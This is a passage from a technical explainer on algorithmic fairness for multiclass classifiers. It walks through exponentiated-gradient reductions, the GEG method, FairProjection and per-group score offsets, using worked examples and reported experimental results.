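rate for a − overall rate ≤ ε, and overall rate − rate for a ≤ ε

Both are linear conditions on averages. Equalized odds has the same form, with a rate for each cell. The method does not cover predictive parity, because precision is an average over the people to whom the classifier assigns a given label, and that set changes with the classifier.

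Each inequality i gets a price λ_i, or Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative. Let v_i(h) be the amount by which classifier h violates the inequality, with a negative value if there is room to spare. The total cost of the classifier is

L(h, λ) = error rate of h + Σ λ_i v_i(h)

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game. A learner picks the classifier that minimizes L, and a second player picks the constraints' multipliers, whose sum is capped at B, to maximize it. At equilibrium, the learner has the lowest error rate on the training data that the constraints allow, except that the cap lets it exceed the permitted violation by about 1/B.

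The players reach an approximate equilibrium by playing repeatedly. In each round the learner trains the best classifier for the current prices. The price-setter keeps a score θ_i for every constraint, starting at zero, adds η v_i to it after each round, and sets

λ_i = B e^(θ_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(θ_j))

This update is called exponentiated gradient, and its learning rate η controls how fast the constraint weights change. Because the score is in the exponent, the weight on a constraint that stays violated grows by repeated multiplication relative to the other weights.

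### One round with numbers

Take the invented bank, which approves 70% of group a and 50% of group b, with 100 applicants in each. Let the tolerance be 0, B be 5 and η be 1. There are four inequalities, so all four prices start at 5/(1 + 4) = 1. The prices for "too high" and "too low" cancel, and the first round is ordinary training. Suppose it produces the bank's existing classifier. The rest of the process is as follows:

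1. The overall approval rate is 60%, so group a is 10 points too high and group b 10 points too low. The scores of the two violated inequalities rise to 0.1 and the other two fall to −0.1.
2. The formula turns these scores into prices of about 1.10 and 0.90. Subtracting one from the other gives a net price on approvals of 0.20 in group a and −0.20 in group b.
3. Each group is half of the applicants, so dividing by the group's share gives a surcharge of 0.40 on every approval in group a and a discount of 0.40 in group b.
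4. The learner adds these to the usual cost of 1 for a mistake. Only the difference between an applicant's two costs matters, so the cheaper decision becomes the training label and the difference becomes the weight.

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, would repay | 0.4 | 1 | Approve | 0.6 |
| Group a, would default | 1.4 | 0 | Refuse | 1.4 |
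| Group b, would repay | −0.4 | 1 | Approve | 1.4 |
| Group b, would default | 0.6 | 0 | Refuse | 0.6 |

The learner then retrains on these weights. If the surcharge ever exceeded 1, repayers in group a would enter the training data as refusals.

Suppose the new classifier overshoots and approves 45% of group a and 65% of group b. The violations are now equal and opposite to the first ones, so the scores return to zero. Neither classifier is fair, but if the bank picks one of the two at random for each applicant, it approves 57.5% of both groups. The method returns such a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds. Like the rule of Zafar and colleagues, the mixture can be group-blind.

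Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four two-label datasets, including a version of Adult with four groups. The method matched or beat the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues within statistical uncertainty. The thresholds removed nearly all the disparity but sometimes led to more errors.

### A cost for every wrong label

A single weight is enough for two labels because there is only one wrong decision. With K labels, the learner needs K costs for each person. Under demographic parity, the cost of giving label k to someone in group a is

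(1 if k is wrong, 0 if it is right) + λ_(a,k)/p_a − Σ_g λ_(g,k)

where λ_(a,k) is the net price of label k in group a and p_a is the group's share of the data. If group a receives "urgent" too often and "no care needed" too rarely, the first label becomes more expensive for its patients and the second cheaper. A routine patient might then cost 1.6 if labelled "urgent" but only 0.7 if sent home. Equalized odds has a separate price for each true label too, and divides it by the share of the cell instead of the group.

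Each inequality has its own Lagrange multiplier, so equalized odds needs 72 multipliers for the hospital with three labels and four groups, and 3,136 for BiasBios.

With very few constraints, an engineer can skip the game. She trains one classifier for each point on a grid of Lagrange multipliers and keeps the one she likes best. This also gives her a single classifier instead of a random mixture. Fairlearn's *grid_search.py* does this for two labels, with ten grid points by default. For demographic parity, two groups need a one-dimensional grid. Four groups need three dimensions, or six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues already considered too much computation. With ten values per dimension, a six-dimensional grid requires training a million models.

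Adding labels makes the grid much larger. Once redundant Lagrange multipliers are removed, the grid has one dimension for each independent equation. For equalized odds, the hospital therefore needs an 18-dimensional grid, which means training 10^18 models.

The price-setter avoids the grid because each round shows which prices to raise. Updating 3,136 numbers takes almost no time compared with training a model. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the game gets within ν of equilibrium in at most

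4ρ²B² log(n + 1)/ν²

rounds, where n is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest violation any classifier could have. Going from 4 inequalities to 3,136 multiplies this limit by only five. Doubling the cap B, which halves the violation it permits, multiplies it by four. The limit is very pessimistic. With B at 20, ν at 0.05 and ρ at 2, it is about four million rounds for just four inequalities.

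### The Generalised Exponentiated Gradient method

Boubekraoui and colleagues extended this game to many labels in March 2026, as the Generalised Exponentiated Gradient method (GEG). GEG can impose demographic parity for every label, equalized odds for every label, or both together, which is called Combined Parity. Each constraint compares one group with the whole population. With two groups and K labels, Combined Parity has 4K + 4K² inequalities, or 48 for three labels and 3,248 for the 28 labels in BiasBios. Since the two criteria usually conflict, Combined Parity needs a tolerance loose enough to allow a compromise.

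Each round of GEG has these steps:

1. Compute the prices from the scores, with B set to 1/δ, where δ is the tolerance.
2. For each person, give every label a reward, which is +1 for the true label and −1 for the others, and adjust it by the prices. (The paper adds the fairness term, which works only if that term counts reductions in the violation.)
3. Use the label with the highest reward as the training label, or keep the true label if no reward is positive.
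4. Set the person's weight to the largest reward in absolute value, and rescale the weights so that they average 1.
5. Train an ordinary classifier, measure its violations and update the scores.

The rounds end when the game is close enough to equilibrium or reaches a maximum number, and GEG returns the mixture.

Steps 3 and 4 let GEG use standard software, but they discard most of the K costs. Suppose a routine patient's adjusted rewards are −3 for "urgent", 0.6 for "routine" and 0.4 for "no care needed". GEG trains on the label "routine" with a weight of 3. Predicting "no care needed" is then penalized by 3, although its reward is only 0.2 lower than that of "routine". The convergence proof allows for this by assuming that the learner's answer is within τ of the best one. But τ also appears in the final guarantee, and the theorem doesn't limit how large τ can be when GEG takes this shortcut.

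*Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* keeps all the costs. It trains a model once to estimate the probability of each true label, then gives each person the label with the lowest expected cost. When the costs change, only the second step has to be repeated, though the fairness version needs to know the person's group at decision time. The in-training version of OptFair, a method by Zhang and colleagues, also solves a series of cost-sensitive problems.

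### Gains and losses in accuracy

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested GEG on seven datasets with three to five labels and on three with two labels. The first seven cover contraceptive choice, crime rates in American communities, drug use, law school admissions, obesity, Parkinson's disease and wine quality. They range from 1,473 to 20,427 examples, and each has only two groups. The groups in the wine data are types of wine, so enforcing fairness between them is purely a technical exercise.

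The main baseline was logistic regression without fairness constraints. The experiments used ten-fold cross-validation and a tolerance of 0.05. In the table, the parity gap after training comes from the version constrained by demographic parity, and the recall gap comes from the version constrained by equalized odds. Each is the largest gap over all labels.

| Data | Labels | Parity gap | Recall gap | Accuracy before | Accuracy, parity | Accuracy, equalized odds | Accuracy, combined |
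|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 3 | 0.12 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 | 60.6% | 60.9% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
| Crime | 5 | 0.38 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.39 | 47.4% | 34.3% | 44.7% | 42.6% |
| Drugs | 3 | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.36 → 0.32 | 68.7% | 68.2% | 69.2% | 68.2% |
| Law school | 3 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.08 | 66.6% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| Obesity | 5 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.57 → 0.37 | 66.8% | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62.3% |
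| Parkinson's | 3 | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.35 → 0.16 | 47.3% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| Wine | 4 | 0.12 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.06 | 45.4% | 45.9% | 46.4% | 45.7% |

The gaps shrank almost everywhere, and accuracy barely changed on datasets with three or four labels. Both datasets with five labels lost accuracy under some constraints. The largest loss was 13 percentage points, on crime under parity. This fits the expectation that fairness constraints reduce accuracy more when there are more labels, but two small datasets are weak evidence.

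Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. The wine classifier had an average recall of 26%, and always predicting the same grade would give 25%, so it had very little information to lose. For obesity, each test fold contains about 15 people per cell if the cells are equally large, so chance alone could produce a recall gap of about 0.2. Combined Parity left a smaller recall gap than the equalized odds version on five of the seven datasets. Extra constraints shouldn't reduce that gap, so chance or incomplete convergence probably explains part of the differences between versions.

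The experiments also compared GEG with two other methods for many labels. One was the relabelling program of Putzel and Lee, which did much worse than no correction. On the law school data, it cut accuracy to 43% and more than doubled the recall gap, to 0.23. Sampling error can't explain this, with over 18,000 people available for fitting, so the cause is probably a problem with the implementation or the way it was run.

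The other method, the Debiaser for Multiple Variables (DEMV), resamples the training data and then trains a single model, and it was much more competitive. On drug use, it had about the same parity gap as GEG's parity version, 0.08, with a smaller recall gap and the same accuracy. At least one version of GEG beat DEMV on both fairness and predictive performance in two thirds of the comparisons using logistic regression, but DEMV did best with random forests.

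GEG had side effects on boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in sequence. On the law school data, the trees were already 100% accurate, perhaps because some feature reveals the label. GEG's parity version cut the parity gap from 0.13 to 0.03 but raised the recall gap from 0.002 to 0.20, because it had to make mistakes to equalize predictions across groups whose true labels differ. On the Parkinson's data, the equalized odds version widened the recall gap from 0.17 to 0.25 and lowered accuracy from 87% to 67%, which is harder to justify.

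### Retraining and random mixtures

Logistic regression took about 2 seconds to train on a laptop. GEG took about 10 seconds with either single criterion and 6 with Combined Parity, even though Combined Parity has more constraints. The extra seconds matter little for a small model, but an engineer whose large model takes a week to train would not want to repeat the training even five times.

The random mixture creates a different problem from random relabelling, because the lottery affects only applicants on whom the classifiers disagree. The bank can't avoid the lottery by drawing one classifier and using it for everybody, since that classifier may favour one group by 20 points. Where a fixed rule matters more, Agarwal and colleagues suggest using a single classifier from the grid, which loses some accuracy or modestly violates the constraints.

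### Constraints that hold only in training

Small cells are a problem because their constraints can greatly change the penalties for decisions about a few people. Suppose a cell has 10 of the 10,000 people in the data, a share of 0.001. A net multiplier of 0.01 on its constraint then changes the penalty for a decision about each of them by about 10, which is ten times the penalty for an ordinary mistake. A flexible model can memorize those 10 people and satisfy the constraint without treating anyone else in the group differently. Agarwal and colleagues allow for such errors in their theory by giving smaller cells looser tolerances, which usually shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the cell's size.

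*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports a gap between training and test violations for related training methods. In one task with 16 constraints on different regions, some with very little data, violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 on test data. The gap was much smaller on larger datasets.

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) proposes fitting the model on one dataset and setting the penalties for violating the constraints on another, so that memorizing the first dataset is not enough to satisfy the constraints. However, *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) found that optimizing fairness on held-out data still didn't produce fair results on test data. Fairness constraints sometimes made disparities on the test data worse, and in an experiment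 on chest X-rays, more equal treatment by sex came with less equal treatment by age.

Holding out data for validation also shrinks cells that were already small. In the Adult experiment of *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, the constraint for Black people relied on 345 positive examples for training and 42 for validation. One method greatly reduced the violations on the training and validation sets, but its violations on the test set were no smaller than the unconstrained model's.

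## Moving predicted probabilities as little as possible

GEG corrects a classifier by training it several times, while Putzel and Lee's relabelling program avoids retraining but uses only the final labels. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) introduced FairProjection, which avoids retraining and uses all the model's predicted probabilities. The method is designed for many labels and many groups together, and replaces the model's probabilities with the closest ones that satisfy the fairness constraints.

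### Measuring the change

Suppose a hospital's model gives a patient probabilities p_1, …, p_K for the K labels, and the correction changes them to h_1, …, h_K. An f-divergence measures the size of the change:

D_f(h ‖ p) = Σ_k p_k f(h_k / p_k) − f(1)

Here f can be any convex function. With f(t) = t log t, the formula becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(h ‖ p) = Σ_k h_k log(h_k / p_k)

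The divergence is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. It depends on ratios, so a change of the same number of percentage points produces a larger divergence when a probability is close to 0 or 1. With two labels, raising a probability from 45% to 55% gives a divergence of 0.02, while raising one from 1% to 11% gives 0.17. FairProjection minimizes the average divergence over all patients, so it mostly changes uncertain predictions.

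### Turning a criterion into rows of a matrix

Alghamdi and colleagues define the tolerance α as a ratio. Under demographic parity, each group's rate for each label must be within a fraction α of the overall rate. If α is 0.1 and the hospital labels 30% of all patients "urgent", each group's rate must be between 27% and 33%. For a label that only 2% of patients receive, the range is 1.8% to 2.2%, which is hard to verify in a small group.

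Let π_a be group a's share of the population and s_a(x) the probability that patient x belongs to it, which is 1 or 0 if the hospital knows her group. The rate of label k in group a is the average of s_a(x) h_k(x)/π_a over all patients, and the overall rate is the average of h_k(x). The upper and lower limits therefore become

average of [s_a(x)/π_a − (1 + α)] × h_k(x) ≤ 0

average of [(1 − α) − s_a(x)/π_a] × h_k(x) ≤ 0

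The brackets don't depend on h, so both conditions are linear in the new probabilities. Each condition is a row of a constraint matrix G(x), which has a column for every label. Its bracket goes in column k, and the other entries in the row are zero.

Equalized odds needs a separate pair of rows for each true label j. The hospital doesn't know a new patient's true label, so the method weights her by p_j(x), the model's probability for j. If the model systematically underestimates how many patients in one group are urgent, the corrected probabilities can satisfy every row and still violate equalized odds. Demographic parity avoids this problem because its rows use only group membership. A third criterion requires the same overall accuracy in every group.

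| Criterion | Rows | 3 labels, 4 groups | 5 labels, 5 groups | 28 labels, 2 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2GK | 24 | 50 | 112 |
| Equalized odds | 2GK² | 72 | 250 | 3,136 |
| Equal accuracy | 2G | 8 | 10 | 4 |

### One number per constraint

Searching directly for the best classifier would mean choosing K probabilities for every possible patient. Duality makes the search much smaller. As in the game of Agarwal and colleagues, each row i has a multiplier λ_i, and the quantity to minimize is the divergence plus the sum of each λ_i times its row's average. Both parts of the total are averages over patients, so once the multipliers are fixed, each patient's best probabilities depend only on her own data. For the KL divergence they are

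h_k(x) = p_k(x) e^(v_k(x)) / Σ_j p_j(x) e^(v_j(x)), where v_k(x) = −Σ_i λ_i G_ik(x)

Each old probability is multiplied by a factor, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The remaining task is to find the multipliers that minimize

average of log Σ_j p_j(x) e^(v_j(x))

This problem is convex. For 1.4 million people and five labels, solving it requires finding 250 multipliers instead of 5.6 million free probabilities, even under equalized odds with five groups. The same multipliers then apply to new patients.

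A solution always exists, because giving each of the K labels a probability of 1/K satisfies all the constraints. For finite data, Alghamdi and colleagues also allow a little slack in the constraints, which amounts to a small penalty on large multipliers.

### Projecting one patient's probabilities

Take two groups of equal size, with demographic parity as the constraint and α = 0.1. Suppose group a receives "urgent" too often and "no care needed" too rarely, and the multipliers for these two rows are 0.5 and 0.2, with all others zero. A patient in group a has probabilities of 45% for "urgent", 35% for "routine" and 20% for "no care needed".

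1. Her group's share is 0.5, so s_a(x)/π_a is 2. The entry for "urgent" is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, and the entry for "no care needed" is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1.
2. The exponents are −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45 for "urgent", 0 for "routine" and 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 for "no care needed".
3. The factors are e^(−0.45) = 0.638, 1 and e^(0.22) = 1.246.
4. Multiplying gives 0.287, 0.350 and 0.249, which add up to 0.886.
5. Dividing by 0.886 gives the new probabilities.

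| | Urgent | Routine | No care needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| After projection, group a | 32.4% | 39.5% | 28.1% |
| After projection, group b | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% |
| After projection, 70% likely to be in group a | 40.4% | 36.5% | 23.1% |

The patient's most likely label changes from "urgent" to "routine". The prediction for a patient in group b with the same original prediction shifts in the opposite direction. The last row shows the group-blind version, where the correction is smaller because the patient's group is uncertain.

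Alghamdi and colleagues argue that threshold methods are hard to extend because they would need a boundary for every combination of a pair of labels and a pair of groups, or 100 boundaries for five labels and five groups. The correct count is 50, because each group needs one boundary for each of the ten pairs of labels. Whichever count is used, the multipliers move all the boundaries together.

### Average probabilities and final labels

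The constraints equalize average probabilities, but the groups can still receive labels at different rates. Suppose that in group a, the model gives every patient a 40% probability of "urgent" and 30% for each of the other two labels. In group b, it gives 40% of patients a 100% probability of "urgent" and the rest 0%. The average probability of "urgent" is 40% in both groups. But if the hospital gives each patient the most likely label, it labels everyone in group a "urgent" and only 40% of group b.

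The hospital can make the rates match by drawing each patient's label at random from her new probabilities. The relabelling method also relies on chance, but here the odds depend on the individual patient. If the hospital chooses labels any other way, it has to check the rates of the final labels separately.

### Splitting the work across people

FairProjection finds the multipliers with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard technique for splitting a large convex problem into small ones. Each round has four steps:

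1. For each person, compute a new set of K exponents, using the current multipliers and a running correction.
2. Average everybody's contribution to each constraint.
3. Update the multipliers by solving a small quadratic problem, with one unknown per constraint.
4. Update each person's running correction for the mismatch between her exponents and the ones the multipliers imply.

The first and last steps treat each person separately, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of people at once. Alghamdi and colleagues timed the KL version with two labels and two groups, excluding the time to train the underlying models:

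| People | Without parallel processing | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.37 minutes | 0.18 minutes |
| 200,000 | 3.53 minutes | 0.32 minutes |
| 500,000 | 9.09 minutes | 0.64 minutes |
| 1.4 million | 25.26 minutes | 1.63 minutes |

They prove that the error in the multipliers shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the rounds needed grow only with the logarithm of the number of people. The time per round is roughly proportional to the number of people times the number of constraints. Equalized odds has 16 constraints with two labels and two groups, and 250 with five of each, so the larger problem could take about 16 times as long, which is still far less time than retraining a large model takes.

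### The Brazilian exam data

Most fairness benchmarks in 2022 were small, American and limited to two labels. Alghamdi and colleagues introduced a much larger one based on the Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio (ENEM), Brazil's national exam for students finishing high school. They started with the government's file for the 2020 exam, which has about 5.78 million entries with scores, demographic data and answers to a questionnaire about family circumstances. They then removed students with missing values, repeat entries and people taking the exam for practice, which left about 1.4 million students and nearly 140 features.

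The task is to predict which of two or five bands a student's humanities score falls into. The data has five race categories, but most experiments merge them into two groups, one of white and Asian students and one of everyone else. Most of the accuracy tests use a sample of 50,000 students.

The speed comparison used all 1.4 million students, with two labels and two groups. FairProjection took between 11 and 12 minutes, including training the underlying models. The method of Agarwal and colleagues took 224 minutes because it retrains the classifier repeatedly. The relabelling method of Hardt and colleagues took 6 minutes, but it produces a single exactly fair solution and offers no choice of tolerances. To try another tolerance with FairProjection, an engineer can keep the trained models and repeat only the correction, which took 1.6 minutes.

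With two labels, FairProjection and the method of Agarwal and colleagues gave the best and most consistent results across four datasets. One was the High School Longitudinal Study (HSLS), with 14,509 American students after cleaning. On HSLS, FairProjection cut the disparity from 0.17 to 0.04 and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The method of Hardt and colleagues reached a lower disparity but lost about 4 points of accuracy.

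The evidence for more than two labels was thinner. Alghamdi and colleagues divided the mathematics results in HSLS into four labels and the ENEM scores into five. They found no other method they could easily compare with FairProjection, so they adapted the code for adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier against a second network trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's predictions. Both methods lost very little accuracy, but FairProjection reduced the disparity more. In further experiments they kept all five racial groups, with two labels and with five, and again reported negligible losses of accuracy. In the example they gave, disparity fell from 0.22 to 0.14, so nearly two thirds of it remained.

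Some of these losses may be small because there was little accuracy to lose. With five labels, the original ENEM model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The disparity score averages each label's gaps in recall and false positive rate, then takes the largest average. Like every one-versus-rest measure, it groups all the other labels together, so it can miss differences between groups in which labels are mistaken for which.

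Researchers have since used FairProjection mainly as a baseline. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) compared it with OPT on Adult and COMPAS. On Adult, at the same 86.1% accuracy, the demographic parity gap was 11.5 percentage points with FairProjection and 11.0 with OPT. The average gap in error rates was 6.7 points with FairProjection and 5.8 with OPT. The reported margins for FairProjection were ±0.3 and ±0.8 points, so OPT's advantage was small. Both datasets have two labels, so the comparison doesn't test how FairProjection handles more than two, the feature that distinguished it in 2022.

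### What the finite-sample guarantee covers

An engineer fits the multipliers on N people and then applies them to others. For the KL version, Alghamdi and colleagues prove that the fitted multipliers are almost as good for the whole population as the best possible ones. At any chosen level of confidence, the population average they are meant to minimize exceeds its lowest possible value by at most a constant divided by √N, so four times as much data halves the bound.

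This indirectly limits how unfair the classifier can be to new people. If the new probabilities violate a constraint by u, raising that constraint's multiplier would improve the average by at least a constant times u². The limit on u therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

The constants also get worse for small groups, because entries in the rows are divided by the group's share of the population. For a group with 1% of the population, the entries can reach about 100, and the bound depends on their squares. The theorem takes the model's probabilities and the estimates of group membership as given. Alghamdi and colleagues warn that performance may decline as the numbers of labels, groups and constraints increase.

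### Closeness and accuracy

The main objection to FairProjection is that staying close to the old probabilities does not necessarily minimize mistakes. Suppose two patients in the same group each need either urgent or routine care, leaving aside "no care needed". The first has a 90% chance of being urgent and the second 55%, and the average probability of "urgent" has to fall from 72.5% to 50%.

| | First patient, "urgent" | Second patient, "urgent" | Average KL divergence | Expected accuracy |
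|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest probabilities | 73% | 27% | 0.14 | 58% |
| Fewest mistakes | 100% | 0% | 0.45 | 67.5% |

The accuracy figures assume that the original probabilities are right and that the hospital draws labels at random from the new ones. The projection spreads the change over both patients, while the most accurate solution gives each of them a definite label. In this example, the hospital could get that solution by choosing each patient's most likely label after the projection, but in general those labels may not satisfy the constraint. Other methods minimize mistakes directly, without projecting the probabilities first. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that their method of this kind achieved a better overall balance than FairProjection on datasets including ENEM.

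The objection is weaker when the probabilities themselves are the product. A hospital might show them to a doctor, who weighs them against other information and chooses the treatment. A common measure of their quality is log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the true label. FairProjection also has a cross-entropy version, with f(t) = −log t. If the original probabilities are right, the expected log loss of the new ones is

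unavoidable uncertainty + D_f(h ‖ p)

Minimizing this divergence is then the same as minimizing the loss. The KL version lacks this property, but the two versions performed similarly in most of the 2022 experiments.

This defence assumes that the original probabilities are right, but if they are, the correction misinforms the doctor. In the worked example, she would see a 32% chance of "urgent" for one patient and 60% for another, when both have a 45% chance. Comparisons within a group are safer. Under demographic parity with known groups, the correction changes the odds of "urgent" against "routine" by the same factor for everyone in a group, so their ranking by those odds stays the same.

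## Shifting each label's score by group

In the example of two patients who each need urgent or routine care, the hospital made the fewest mistakes by leaving the 90% patient as "urgent" and moving the 55% patient to "routine". It can do this by subtracting the same number, anywhere between 0.10 and 0.80, from both patients' scores for "urgent" and then choosing each patient's higher-scoring label as usual.

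Correcting the scores works for any number of labels and groups. For demographic parity, equal recall and equalized odds, the most accurate fair classifier still outputs the label with the highest corrected score. Under demographic parity, when the hospital knows each patient's group, the correction is one offset for each label in each group. These offsets move the K(K − 1)/2 boundaries in each group together, so (G − 1)(K − 1) free numbers control the boundaries in all G groups. BiasBios has 28 occupations and two genders, so 27 numbers control 756 boundaries.

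### Deriving the offsets

Let p_k(x) be the probability that patient x truly has label k, and h_k(x) the probability that the hospital gives her that label. Let π_a be group a's share of the population and r_a(k) the rate at which the group receives label k, which is the average of h_k(x) over the group. The expected accuracy is

Σ_a π_a × (average over group a of Σ_k p_k(x) h_k(x))

Exact parity requires r_a(k) = q_k for every group and label, where the hospital can choose the common rates q_k. As in the game of Agarwal and colleagues, each equation gets a multiplier, μ_(a,k). Subtracting Σ μ_(a,k) (r_a(k) − q_k) from the accuracy and collecting terms gives the Lagrangian:

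Σ_a π_a × (average over group a of Σ_k [p_k(x) − μ_(a,k)/π_a] h_k(x)) + Σ_k q_k Σ_a μ_(a,k)

Because q_k is free, the multipliers for each label must add up to zero across the groups. With the multipliers fixed, the hospital can decide each patient separately, and does best by giving her the label with the largest bracket. Writing b_(a,k) for −μ_(a,k)/π_a, the rule is

label = the k with the largest p_k(x) + b_(a,k), where Σ_a π_a b_(a,k) = 0 for every label k

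If the offset rule is fair, no other fair rule is more accurate. Under any fair rule, all groups receive label k at the same rate, so the offsets cancel out across the population and the average corrected score equals the expected accuracy. The offset rule gives each patient the label with her highest corrected score, so no other rule can have a higher average.

Only (G − 1)(K − 1) of the GK offsets are free. Requiring the offsets to balance removes K. Adding the same number to all the offsets in one group doesn't change anyone's label, which removes another G − 1.

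The balance condition also gives the smaller group larger offsets. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, the smaller group's offsets are nine times as large as the larger group's, with the opposite sign. Changing a small group's rates means changing fewer decisions, so the most accurate way to reach parity leaves the majority's boundaries almost unchanged.

If the hospital allows a tolerance around a shared centre, a group gets an offset for a label only when its rate for that label is at the edge of the permitted range. Groups with rates strictly inside the range keep their original score for that label.

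To find the offsets, the hospital minimizes

Σ_a π_a × (average over group a of the largest p_k(x) + b_(a,k))

subject to the balance condition. The problem is convex, and a tolerance only adds a penalty on the size of the multipliers. If a group receives a label too often, reducing the total means lowering that label's offset. This step needs scores and group memberships but no true labels.

Denis, Elie and colleagues derived this rule for two groups and any number of labels in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021). With two labels, it reduces to the familiar threshold for each group. They also showed that if the ordinary classifier violates the tolerance, the best fair classifier's largest gap exactly equals the tolerance. Their method constrains the labels that people receive, whereas FairProjection constrains the labels' average probabilities. They reported that FairProjection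 seemed unable to reach exact parity in their comparison.

### How two offsets move three boundaries

Suppose the hospital has two groups of equal size, and a patient's probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The offsets for group a are −0.05, +0.05 and 0, so those for group b are +0.05, −0.05 and 0.

| | Urgent | Routine | No care needed | Label received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Urgent |
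| After the offsets for group a | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Routine |
| After the offsets for group b | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Urgent |

In group a, "urgent" now has to be 0.10 more probable than "routine" and 0.05 more probable than "no care needed" to be chosen. "Routine" can be chosen over "no care needed" even when it is up to 0.05 less probable. The hospital changed only two scores, but this moved all three boundaries between labels.

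Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, draw this as a triangle with a label at each corner. Each patient is a point in the triangle, closer to the labels that are more probable for her. The three boundaries form a Y, whose centre starts where each label has a probability of one third. The offsets slide the Y without turning it. In group a, they move its centre to probabilities of about 0.383, 0.283 and 0.333. Two numbers locate a point in a triangle, so three labels need only two free numbers for each group that can move independently.

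A patient whose most probable label leads the next by more than 0.10 keeps that label. This is a big advantage over Putzel and Lee's relabelling method, which could send home a patient with an obvious heart attack as easily as a borderline case.

### Demographic parity as a transport problem

Xian and colleagues extended the result to any number of groups by treating classification as transport. Giving a patient a label means moving her point to that label's corner. They set the cost at half the sum of the absolute changes in her probabilities. For label k this is

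½ [(1 − p_k) + Σ_(j≠k) p_j] = 1 − p_k

which is the probability that the label is wrong. For the patient above, "urgent" costs 0.55, "routine" 0.60 and "no care needed" 0.85. The average cost of moving everybody is therefore the expected error rate.

Suppose the hospital decides what share of a group should end up at each corner. The lowest cost of moving the group there is half the Wasserstein distance between the group's original distribution and its final one. Demographic parity requires the same final distribution q for every group, so the lowest possible error rate is

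the smallest value, over all q, of Σ_a π_a × ½ W(r_a, q)

Here r_a is the distribution of group a's probabilities, and W is the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein barycenter of several distributions is a kind of average that minimizes the total distance to them. In this problem, it can have weight only at the corners. An offset in effect reduces the distance to a corner, and the right offsets move the right number of people to each one.

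Researchers had already used this idea for numerical predictions. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) showed that the best predictor under demographic parity solves a barycenter problem. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes the procedure as learning each group's distribution of predictions, finding a common distribution close to all of them, and computing how to move each group's predictions to that distribution while changing them as little as possible.

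The formula makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy parity must cost. Suppose two groups of equal size have these true labels, and the hospital can identify every one with certainty:

| | Urgent | Routine | No care needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Group b | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The hospital has to change the labels of at least 20% of one group, or split the changes between the groups. Either way, at least 10% of all patients receive a wrong label.

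When predictions are certain, parity does not reduce accuracy only if the groups have the same mix of true labels. Xian and colleagues point out that this condition is not enough when predictions are uncertain. For example, suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the patients in each are urgent and the rest routine. The model knows which patients are which in group b, but gives everyone in group a a 60% chance of being urgent. Without a constraint, the hospital labels all of group a and 60% of group b "urgent", and is right 80% of the time. The most accurate way to equalize the shares labeled "urgent" is to label 40% of group a "routine", which lowers overall accuracy to 76%.

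To find offsets from data, Xian and colleagues first solve a linear program that assigns labels to the people in a sample. Those assignments don't cover a new patient whose probabilities are slightly different, so they then solve another small program for each group to find offsets that reproduce the assignments. The labels from the offsets can differ from the original assignments only for people who lie exactly on a boundary.

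Xian and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on four datasets. One version of ACSIncome, a set of 1.6 million American census records, had five racial groups and five income bands. The method reached lower disparities than FairProjection and balanced disparity against accuracy better, especially with many labels, as in BiasBios. Where data were plentiful, the measured disparity closely followed the chosen tolerance. With five groups and five labels, however, the disparity never reached zero. They suspect this is because the smaller groups had too little data. Their theory supports this explanation, since it allows an excess disparity of roughly √(K/n_a), where n_a is the number of people in the smallest group.

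### The correction for equalized odds

Equalized odds compares groups within each true label, so the hospital has to use the model's probabilities in place of the unknown label, as FairProjection does. A patient with a 40% chance of being routine counts as 0.4 of a routine patient. Repeating the derivation with these weights gives the corrected score

p_k(x) + Σ_j b_(a,j,k) p_j(x)

Each group now has a K × K table of corrections, with one row for each true label j. Removing the redundant entries leaves (G − 1)K(K − 1) free numbers, the same as the number of independent equations.

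Suppose the hospital labels too many of group a's routine patients "urgent", and the only nonzero correction is −0.2 for that mistake. The patient with probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 now scores 0.45 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.37 for "urgent", so her label becomes "routine". Another patient has probabilities 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40. She is unlikely to be routine, so her score for "urgent" falls only to 0.42 and she keeps that label. A fixed offset of −0.08 would have lowered her score to 0.37, below the 0.40 for being sent home.

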